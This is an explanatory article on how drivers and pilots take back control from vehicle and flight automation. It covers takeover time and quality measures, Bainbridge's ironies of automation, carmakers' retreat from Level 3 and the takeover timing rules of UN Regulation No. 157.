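# Takeover performance after long periods of automated driving and flight

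## How people take back control of cars and aircraft

Takeover performance is how quickly and how well a person resumes control of a car or aircraft that automation has been running. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Many automated cars, and all airliners in passenger service, still rely on a person for situations the automation cannot handle. That person may have spent the previous minutes or hours watching the road, the instruments or, in some cars, a film. Standby capacity is a person's ability to take over from automation and act well when needed, even when they are not using it.

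### Automation in cars

The usual vocabulary for automated cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This standard, from an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions a typical driver could manage). The levels depend on who performs which part of driving. The parts include steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, and planning manoeuvres.

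At Level 2, or supervised automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The system can recognise and respond to only some of what happens around it, so the driver has to handle the rest and take over immediately when needed, possibly without warning. Engineers and researchers call it a silent failure when automation fails or reaches a limit without alerting the person in charge. SAE International defines the roles by what the design expects of people, not by what they actually do, so someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver but is neglecting that role.

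At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and the person may look away. When the car is about to leave those conditions, or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. Under the standard, the system should then keep driving for at least several seconds. If a radar sensor fails, for instance, the car issues the request and keeps driving but slows down while the person gets ready. Some faults, such as a broken suspension part, may not trigger a request, and under the standard the person in the driving seat should notice these too.

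Level 3 cars differ in what they do if nobody responds. Some can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop, and may pull onto the hard shoulder if it is clear. Others stop in their lane. Level 3 does not guarantee that the car can always reach a safe stop by itself. That guarantee starts at Level 4, where the person is a passenger and need not respond to anything.

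### Automation in the cockpit

An airliner's automation has several parts, which pilots can switch on and off in different combinations. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes two of them, the autopilot and the flight director. The autopilot uses electrically driven devices called servos to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. It can hold an altitude, turn to a heading or follow a route. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to follow the chosen path and displays them as command bars on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon. A pilot flying by hand keeps the aircraft symbol lined up with the bars. When the autopilot is engaged, it follows the same commands.

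The other two parts are the autothrottle (autothrust in Airbus aircraft), which sets engine power, and the flight management computer, which stores the route and its planned speeds and altitudes. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for crews, describes two ways of directing the aircraft. In selected guidance, the pilots dial in a target, such as a heading or an altitude, and the aircraft goes to it. In managed guidance, the aircraft follows the whole plan the crew has entered in the computer.

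The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle adjusts power, the flight director works out how far to pitch or bank, and the flight management computer does much of the navigation. "Flying by hand" can therefore mean quite different things. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, the pilot moves the controls, but the computer still calculates the pitch and bank. In raw-data flying, with both off, the pilot has to build up a picture of the flight from the basic instruments and decide on every input.

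The tasks of the autopilot and autothrust also change during a flight. Airbus explains that in a climb, the autothrust holds a fixed power setting and the autopilot controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. In level cruise, the autothrust controls airspeed and the autopilot uses the nose to hold altitude. A pilot who disconnects both therefore takes over different tasks in a climb than in cruise.

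### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a video. A crash has blocked the lane ahead. The car's sensors detect the obstruction, but the system cannot deal with it, a situation called a system limit. The car issues a takeover request, perhaps a tone together with a light or a vibration, and keeps driving for the moment.

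A driver who is watching a video when an obstruction appears ahead is out of the loop, meaning no longer following the situation closely enough to act on it at once. The driver first looks at the road and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, often while still working out what is wrong. They then make their first deliberate input, turning the wheel or pressing the brake to deal with the obstruction. Control is stable only after they have checked the neighbouring lane, completed the manoeuvre and settled the car on its new course.

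The time budget is how long the driver has to act after the takeover request. For an obstacle in the lane, researchers usually calculate it as the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at its present speed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, includes experiments with budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at 120 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 33.3 metres per second, or about 233 metres in 7 seconds. If the driver first turns the wheel after 3 seconds, the car has already travelled 100 metres, which leaves about 133 metres for the manoeuvre.

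Those remaining 4 seconds matter as much as the first 3. Liang and colleagues write the relation as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the margin a designer adds to the time a driver is likely to need to take over. The equation is hard to use because the system has to issue the takeover request before anyone knows how long this particular driver will take.

### What researchers measure

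Takeover time is the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering, braking or equivalent input. Many studies detect that input with a threshold, commonly a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or brake pedal travel of more than 10%. However, the international standard ISO 21959 ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", a phrase that Liang and colleagues found researchers interpret in two ways. Some take it to mean the first deliberate input. Others take it to mean physical readiness, and stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button to switch to manual driving.

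The difference is large enough to distort comparisons between studies. If the driver in the example gripped the wheel after 1.5 seconds and steered after 3, a laboratory that timed the grip would report half the takeover time of one that timed the steering. Adding a constant would not correct for this. Earlier studies cited in the review found that the time to reach physical readiness changes little between takeover scenarios, possibly because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. An experiment that stops timing at hands on the wheel could therefore find no difference between an easy takeover and a hard one, even though an experiment that waited for a deliberate input would find a clear difference. Papers also use different names for the same measure, such as "takeover time" and "takeover reaction time". Published averages range from under 1 second to almost 20 seconds, and they mean little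 unless the reader knows which action ended the timing.

Takeover time shows only when the driver acted. Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the vehicle afterwards. Researchers judge it by collisions, by the distance or time left before a collision, by how sharply the car accelerates, brakes or swerves, and by how far it strays from a sensible path. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature, some of which concern the driver's comfort or workload, and found no generally accepted criterion.

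These indicators can give conflicting results for the same manoeuvre. A common one is the minimum time to collision, the smallest gap in seconds that the car reaches before it is clear of the obstacle. In a 2016 study, Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum as a sign of a good takeover. Radlmayr and colleagues objected in 2018 that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A driver who brakes hard may score well on time to collision but badly on deceleration, and on a busy motorway the deceleration could matter more to the driver behind. When two studies reach opposite conclusions about the same warning or the same length of automated driving, the choice of indicator is one of the first things to check.

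### How a pilot's takeover differs

Timing often starts at a different point for aircraft than for cars. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), which gives manufacturers guidance on getting autopilots and related systems certified, divides the sequence after a failure into recognition, reaction and recovery. Recognition is the point at which a pilot could be expected to see the need for action from an alert, the instruments or the aircraft's motion. Reaction is the delay between that point and the start of the recovery.

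FAA guidance gives times for these steps in tests. When a fault drives the controls hard in one direction, the tester should normally allow at least 1 second for recognition. In climb, cruise or descent, the tester then waits another 3 seconds before starting the recovery, for a total of at least 4 seconds. On approach, where the FAA assumes that the pilot is watching closely, this added wait is 1 second, and in the last 80 feet or so before landing there is none. These times are assumptions about a reasonably attentive pilot, not measurements of real crews. If a slow fault makes the aircraft begin to drift sideways in cruise, the FAA accepts that the crew may not notice for "a significant period of time" unless a bank-angle alert goes off.

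A driver usually has seconds to take over, but can often see the reason for the request through the windscreen. A pilot at cruising altitude often has longer, because there is nothing nearby to hit, but may find the problem much harder to diagnose. The aircraft may be leaving its path because a sensor has failed, somebody entered the wrong waypoint, or the pilot is mistaken about which automated function is active or what it will do next (mode confusion). Some of these causes look alike on the instruments at first. Airbus tells crews not to analyse the anomaly or reprogram the computer until they have restored the flight path and airspeed.

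Unlike drivers, pilots work in pairs, one flying and one monitoring, and can take back control in stages. They can switch from managed to selected guidance, then disconnect the autopilot and follow the flight director, and finally turn off the flight director and fly on raw data. A driver answering a Level 3 request takes on the whole task at once. But taking over in stages helps little if the crew has misunderstood the problem. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which advises airlines on procedures and training, accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors during abnormal events, and these errors stem from weak cognitive skills. The pilots may have had the handling skills they needed but not understood the situation.

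### Three time scales of disuse

A time budget measures how urgent a takeover is, but it doesn't measure how long the person has gone without driving or flying. That period can be one of three quite different lengths.

Within one journey, a person goes without manual control for minutes or hours. This is too short a time to forget how to steer, so lost skill is an unlikely explanation if a driver takes over badly after an hour of automation. The main concern is the person's state at takeover, including where their attention is and how awake they are. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, an exhaustion that can also come from long, monotonous monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy.

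Skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, can develop over months, even in people who are never away from work. The FAA reports that airline pilots, on average, fly by hand for only a small portion of their flight time, usually just takeoff and landing. Company practice can reduce this further, and the Airbus briefing note recommends keeping the autopilot and autothrust engaged throughout ordinary flights. On long routes that carry extra pilots, some crew members get even fewer chances to handle the aircraft. A pilot may therefore log hundreds of hours in a year but do very little raw-data flying.

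Comparisons of skill over a career involve people with different histories. One captain may have flown by hand for a decade before moving to a highly automated aircraft, while a younger colleague may have flown almost nothing but highly automated aircraft. If the younger pilot handles the aircraft less well, the reason may be that they never fully learned the skill, rather than that it decayed. The same problem will arise with drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering.

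On each of these time scales, the question is whether people keep the ability to take over when they don't use it, but evidence from one scale does not settle the question for the others. An hour in a driving simulator can show that a driver's attention wanders, but not what a year without practice does. Similarly, a test of pilots' hand-flying after several months shows little about how alert they were in the fifth hour of a particular night flight. The remedies also differ. Rest or a change of task might restore a tired driver, while a pilot who has lost a skill needs practice and one who never acquired it needs training.

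## The case against relying on a standby human

The most pessimistic view is that automation erodes the abilities people need to take over, so a system that is safe only when a person steps in is not safe enough. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and took some examples from flight decks.

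### Why the operator's job gets harder

Bainbridge argues that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the other tasks, mainly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and she gives five reasons to expect problems with this arrangement.

The first argument is that manual skill needs practice. Earlier studies compared how operators moved a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the process moved smoothly to the target. Inexperienced operators overshot and corrected, so it swung back and forth. Without practice, people lose the finer parts of such a skill, especially judging how large an input to make and when to make it. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore control the process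 like a beginner, having to make a change and wait to see what happens. If the result looks wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the input was misjudged, and working that out adds to the workload.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to invent a response, which takes a good understanding of how the process behaves. But people readily recall only what they use often, and they build this understanding by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that experience.

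Bainbridge noted that many of the people monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand, and reported concern that the plants were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have the same experience. If that is right, a good safety record in the first decades of automation does not show that human monitoring will keep working, because the record is partly due to training that no longer takes place.

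Her third premise concerns the operator's picture of what the process is doing now. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. A driver can see the road and needs far less than half an hour, but still has to work out which cars are nearby and how fast they are moving.

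People are also poor at watching for rare events. Citing work Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring. But someone must then notice if the alarm fails, and an operator who has watched the system work properly for months will probably not be checking. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour figure applies to displays on which almost nothing changes, so it is not a safe limit for drivers or pilots, whose surroundings differ.

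Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Because the situation calls for unusual actions, they need more skill and a lighter workload than in ordinary manual control. The automation may also have hidden the fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer could.

Together, these premises mean that better automation can make the problem worse. An operator whose system fails every week gets regular practice, but one whose system fails once in ten years may never have handled a failure. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

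The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, and not all of its premises apply to every standby human. The premises about skill and knowledge matter little for someone who drives by hand every day and uses automation only on the motorway, though that driver can still lose track of the traffic. The vigilance premise applies to pilots and to drivers using supervised automation, who have to keep watching, but not to Level 3 drivers, who can stop watching and depend on the alarm working.

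Bainbridge also cites some evidence that automation can help in an emergency. In a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, possibly because they did not have to fly by hand. This benefit lasts only as long as the autopilot keeps working.

### Handing over an obstacle the car has already detected

Many experiments give the driver 7 seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, the car would have to detect an obstacle 233 metres ahead to give that much warning. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, doubt that its sensors could do so reliably. If they are right, the driver would get less time than the experiments assume. A car that could detect the obstacle that early should also be able to brake or steer to avoid it, so it is unclear why it should hand a potentially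 lethal situation to a person.

A simple calculation supports the second half of this argument. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, with firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, that comes to:

33.3² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 111 metres

A car that began braking when it detected the obstacle would stop with about 122 metres to spare. If it instead kept its speed for 3 seconds until the driver braked equally hard, it would stop with only about 22 metres to spare.

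The calculation assumes that the system correctly identifies the need to stop. A sensor may detect an object that the system cannot identify as either a stationary lorry or a sheet of plastic, and braking hard for plastic on a busy motorway could cause a crash. A person might make a better decision, although the car could also begin to slow down while requesting a takeover.

De Winter and colleagues argue that if a car could issue takeover requests unfailingly, it could also drive itself completely. This does not always follow, because recognising a limit is sometimes much easier than dealing with it. A car's map can show that the motorway is about to end even if the car cannot drive through the town beyond it. A car may also detect that a radar has failed but be unable to continue safely for long.

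The authors accept part of this point. Cars can learn of roadworks and motorway exits from maps and satellite positioning, so a system could give 20 seconds' warning or more. They also expect drivers to keep taking over occasionally until cars are fully automated. Their argument is therefore much stronger against sudden handovers for an obstacle ahead than against planned handovers at a known place. While criticising simulator studies as unrealistic, they also doubt that an ethics review board would allow such a test in a real car without extreme precautions, and ask why companies should then sell the same arrangement to the public.

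### Developers who dropped the standby driver

Google's self-driving car project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, gave up on the standby driver after a trial with its own employees. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the trial began in the autumn of 2012. Volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway on their commute, merged into traffic, settled into a lane and turned on the self-driving feature. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew cameras were recording them.

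The volunteers liked the system. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they did not pay attention as they had promised, and one turned around at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. The team considered ways to keep drivers engaged but chose to develop cars that needed no human intervention.

In a speech that Waymo (2019) published, John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said the company had planned to sell a hands-off motorway system, known internally as "AutoPilot", that the driver would still supervise. He said the company tested it in early 2013 and ended the trial after a few weeks, when a driver fell asleep at 90 km/h. He concluded that the better a driver-assistance system is, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

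Krafcik also extended this conclusion to systems that warn the driver. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reported that the company had judged it unsafe to rely on drivers to step in when an alert sounds. In Krafcik's view, people find it hard to take over because they have "lost contextual awareness".

Google's trial is good evidence that people stop watching, even when they have promised to keep watching and know they are being filmed, but it is weaker evidence about takeovers. The published accounts include no takeover times or failed takeovers, and the volunteers were using a system they had to supervise, not one that let them look away until it alerted them. The company's conclusion about alerts was an inference. Google also wanted to remove the driver so that it could carry people who cannot drive.

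Ford made a similar decision in 2017 not to offer Level 3 automation. Its product development chief, Raj Nair, said in an interview carried by SupplyChainBrain that trained engineers struggled to maintain "situational awareness" in test cars, even with a second engineer on board to watch them. Ford denied reports that its engineers had fallen asleep, according to ITS International's *Ford engineers falling asleep at the wheel*, but confirmed the decision. Its stated reason was that a high level of automation short of full autonomy could give drivers a false sense of security and make it hard for them to regain awareness and control.

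Volvo's objection was more about responsibility. In Robotics Law Journal's *Level 3 Automation* (2017), Gun Bengtsson, a safety communication manager at Volvo, pointed out that a Level 3 driver does not have to monitor the car but is still the fallback if something goes wrong. Volvo thought this could confuse people and lead them to trust the system too much. It preferred to go straight from Level 2, where the driver is clearly responsible, to Level 4, where Volvo would accept liability.

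Carmakers never fully agreed on whether to rely on a standby driver. In 2017, Audi and General Motors believed that drivers could take over when needed, while Ford rejected automation that used the driver as its fallback. Ford has since changed course and plans to offer "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028 (InsideEVs, 2026). If that system still relies on the driver to take over, it will be the kind of automation Ford rejected.

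Mercedes-Benz and BMW have retreated from Level 3, but largely for commercial and regulatory reasons. Mercedes' Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and, in the United States, only in California and Nevada. The company told WardsAuto that it was leaving the system out of the US 2026 S-Class after reassessing regulation there and the value to customers. In November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said Level 3 had arrived early and been of limited practical use. Mercedes now intends to skip it and go to Level 4, which Burzer expects after 2030, according to 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026), a Chinese news report. BMW also dropped Level 3 from its revised 7 Series, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global Mobility (2026) notes that BMW's newer Level 2 system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the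 cost.

Both companies have turned to supervised automation, which relies on the driver more heavily, so these withdrawals are poor evidence that carmakers have lost faith in standby humans. A driver who could read a book in a traffic jam now has to watch the road throughout, often at much higher speeds, and vigilance research suggests people do this badly.

### Silent failures and automatic stops

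Defenders of the standby human have two main replies. One is that people notice problems that the automation misses. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) of 159,840 disengagements, occasions on which a test car left automated mode. Human safety drivers started about three-quarters of them, before the automation had detected a problem and requested a takeover.

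The safety drivers' interventions were a substantial contribution, although the count does not show how many prevented a crash, and some may have been precautionary. These drivers were trained and had the job of watching the road, yet one of them failed to prevent a fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film, as the system allows, is much less likely to notice a silent failure.

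The other reply is that the car can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over. A reporter for Good Morning America (2023) described how Drive Pilot signalled for help with increasingly loud beeps and a tug on the seat belt. If she had not responded within 10 seconds, the car would have alerted the authorities. Volvo planned to go further in its Level 4 trials. IBTimes UK's *Volvo dig at Tesla Autopilot exposes issues with categorising autonomous car technologies* quoted Volvo's Trent Victor as saying that if the driver was asleep or watching a film, the car would stop itself and Volvo would still take responsibility.

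The two replies are hard to combine. A person has to be watching to catch a silent failure, which brings back the vigilance problem. A minimal-risk manoeuvre allows the person to stop watching, but the car starts one only when it detects a need for it. If the car has not detected a lorry ahead, it will neither request a takeover nor stop.

Where the car does recognise its limit, the value of a standby driver depends on how the driver's performance compares with an automatic stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 driver in 20 fails to answer a request, that the car then stops automatically, and that 1 automatic stop in 100 ends in a collision. If every driver who answers takes over safely, and the two kinds of failure are independent, 1 request in 2,000 ends in a collision, compared with 1 in 100 for a car that always stops by itself. An unreliable driver can therefore still make the system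 much safer. But if 1 in 100 of the drivers who answer also collide, the overall rate is 1 in 100, the same as without a driver. The failures may not be independent, since a blocked sensor could both trigger the request and make the stop more dangerous.

The manoeuvre therefore makes Level 3 workable, but it is needed because the driver is not a reliable final safeguard. The driver's remaining job is to do better than a stop, for example by keeping the car moving instead of leaving it stationary in a motorway lane. A dependable stop also requires much of the equipment that a driverless car needs. Bengtsson said that backup systems were required for Level 4 but not for Level 3. Mercedes, however, told WardsAuto that moving from its supervised system to Level 3 would mainly mean adding fully redundant steering, braking and power.

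Bainbridge had already recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She thought failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Stopping a car on a clear hard shoulder fits her first case reasonably well. Her example of a process that cannot simply shut down is an aircraft in flight. When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to keep the aircraft flying, so its safety still depends on the skills she expected to fade.

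## The case that people can step back in when warned

The case for the standby driver depends partly on the fact that a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop. Supporters of conditional automation can accept that people are bad at watching for rare events, because the design doesn't require the driver to watch. The driver only has to respond to a signal, and the car keeps driving until they do.

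### Why responding should be easier than watching

People practise driving so far beyond basic competence that steering and braking take little conscious thought. Drivers who use automation only on motorways also keep practising on other roads. The car can detect many of its limits in advance, because its map shows where the motorway ends and its sensors can register heavy rain or missing lane markings.

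*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns this argument into conditions for approving a car. It requires an active system to "manage all situations including failures". On this view, the driver may look away because the car does all of the driving, not because people recover well from surprises.

A person is also useful for situations that are easy for people and hard for software. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for official UN guidance, suggests that handing control to the driver could be an appropriate response to instructions from road-safety agents, such as a police officer directing traffic.

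### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The original version, in force from January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

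The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The car must keep checking for signs of availability, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to a control that only the driver uses. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must immediately give a warning. If the driver does not respond to the warning within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

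A driver who falls asleep could therefore go up to 45 seconds without a takeover request, although a manufacturer can set stricter limits. The check can also classify a driver as "available" who knows nothing about the traffic, because someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves normally.

**Issuing the request.** The timing depends on the reason. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must give enough notice that it could come to a complete stop before the event if the driver never responded. Suppose it travels at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, waits 10 seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. The distance it needs is:

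(36.1 × 10) + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 524 metres

The stop itself takes about 9 seconds, so the request has to come about 19 seconds before the car would be stationary. At that speed, the regulation requires a forward sensor range of only 150 metres, so the car needs a map or other advance information to give this much notice.

The regulation describes unplanned events as unknown in advance but very likely to happen, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects one of these events or a failure that affects the system's ability to meet the requirements.

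At any speed at which the system operates, the car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without relying on the driver. The minimum detection range at 120 km/h is 130 metres, and the car needs 111 metres to stop under firm braking. At that speed it covers 130 metres in less than 4 seconds, which is too little time to depend on someone who is watching a video.

Under the regulation, the car brakes and the driver takes over when they can. This answers much of de Winter and colleagues' objection to handing control to the driver when the car has already detected an obstacle. It also makes the common laboratory test, in which a driver has 7 seconds to avoid a blocked lane, harsher than what a driver should face in an approved car. However, the regulation accepts that a car may be unable to avoid every collision outside the situations it specifies.

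The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a warning the driver can feel, or both. At the same time, the car must switch off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but should not normally stop yet. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.

If the driver responds to the warning by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that they are attentive. It can do this by checking that they are looking mainly at the road, that they are looking at the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly towards driving. The driver can also take control by braking while holding the wheel. The regulation doesn't require a gaze check in that case, so a startled driver could get control before understanding the situation.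 However, the car may weaken or block an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision.

The car may not switch automatically to a supervised mode that continues to steer or control speed. Emergency braking stays available, and the car may reduce its steering support gradually.

If the driver does not take over, the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the takeover request starts. The regulation sets no latest time. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing, so at 130 km/h an unresponsive driver has about 19 seconds before the car stops. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, without the 10-second wait.

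These timings appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises later supplements on matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, but no summary mentions takeover timing. In September 2026 the UN working party that drafts these rules was still discussing changes, including one to the safety management provisions.

### Newer rules leave more to the manufacturer

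On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

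Both cover cars with and without a standby driver, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company. If a feature relies on a "fallback user", the car must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

Regulation No. 157 sets its requirements in seconds, but the new rules rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts put less weight on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements.

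Requiring a safety case instead of a fixed minimum warning time could improve takeovers if regulators ask for good evidence. A manufacturer might have to show that its drivers have enough time to take over at 130 km/h, whereas a fixed minimum of 10 seconds could encourage it to provide no more than that. But a manufacturer could use a weak safety case, based on an average from a few alert volunteers, to justify a short warning. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the rules but cautioned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

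The European Union also has approval rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They apply to fully automated vehicles, so they do not set how much time a Level 3 driver should get to take over.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that it would also strengthen user training to prevent misuse. By late June 2026 the standard had been drafted and was going through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on China.org.cn. The training requirement matters for the standby driver because Regulation No. 157 places its takeover requirements on the vehicle and its maker.

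The United States had no comparable federal regulation as of March 2026. Sidley explains that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that adopting the UN text would not automatically change US law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

### Which Level 3 cars reached customers

Most of the Level 3 systems that carmakers have offered were for slow motorway traffic. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with such a system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot the same year, according to EVMagz, and later offered it in Germany at up to 95 km/h. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the system reached American customers in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series in Germany,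 at up to 60 km/h, until it revised the model.

After Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class, EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it later in 2026 too. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes still planned at that point to release a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the maximum under Regulation No. 157. It had given up that plan by November 2026.

TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the withdrawal to mounting costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Neither these reasons nor the regulatory and commercial ones Mercedes gave include drivers failing to take over. Mercedes was also still improving the system in cars it had already sold. In June 2025 its American arm announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones (MBUSA, 2025).

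Commercial use has not disproved the supporters' view, but it has barely tested it, because the cars were few and mostly operated where a takeover is easiest. At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, and it can then stop in another 35 metres at the regulation's normal braking limit. At 130 km/h the two distances are 361 and 163 metres. Stopping in the lane is also less hazardous when the surrounding traffic is moving slowly. A good record in traffic jams would therefore be weak evidence that drivers can take over safely at full motorway speed.

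### What has to be true for this to work

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, and manufacturers must declare the types of situation that will trigger a request. Their list can cover only the limits they have thought of, and the sensors must still detect them. If the system failed without detecting its own failure, the driver would get no request.

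Drivers also have to be able to wake up when alerted. Monitoring can detect a driver's closed eyes, but it cannot ensure that the driver will be fit to drive 10 seconds after an alarm. When the car asks a sleeping driver to take over, it may need to plan for probably having to stop.

The time allowed must suit slow responders as well as average ones. Suppose 100,000 cars each issue one request a day. If 1 driver in 100 needs more than 10 seconds to take over, about 1,000 cars a day could begin stopping on motorways, even if the average driver takes over in 4 seconds. The regulation also lets the system switch off once the driver has gripped the wheel and glanced at the road, so some drivers who respond within 10 seconds may take control before they understand the traffic.

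A longer warning would help, but the car can give one only if it identifies the limit early enough. At 130 km/h, every additional 5 seconds of warning requires another 180 metres of notice. A map can provide that for a motorway exit, but not for a load that has just fallen from a lorry.

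## The case that some abilities last and others fade

A third view holds that taking over requires several abilities, which fade at different speeds and for different reasons. On this view, "can people still take over?" is too broad a question, because a pilot may handle the aircraft well and still be unable to work out what has gone wrong. The pessimists and the defenders of the standby driver often have different abilities in mind. Bainbridge's plant operator has lost the feel for small adjustments, while a commuter who drives by hand every day has only lost track of the traffic.

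### The abilities a takeover needs

If an airliner's autopilot disconnects in cruise because an airspeed sensor has failed, the pilot needs hand-eye control to scan the instruments and hold the aircraft steady, and must recall the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot has to keep track of where the aircraft is and what should happen next, and work out which instrument is wrong. The pilot also needs to know the current situation, including the speed and altitude just before the failure and the weather ahead.

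The other two abilities are alertness and willingness to act. Someone who notices a problem but waits for the automation to correct it may take over too late, even if they have every skill the job requires.

Hand-eye control, recall of procedures and diagnosis are learned skills, which people lose over months or years. A driver's knowledge of the surrounding traffic can go out of date in seconds, and alertness can fall over hours as the driver grows drowsy. Willingness to take over may depend on experience, since a driver who has seen the car handle a situation by itself a hundred times has some reason to wait. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) divides flying more simply into hand-eye and cognitive skills.

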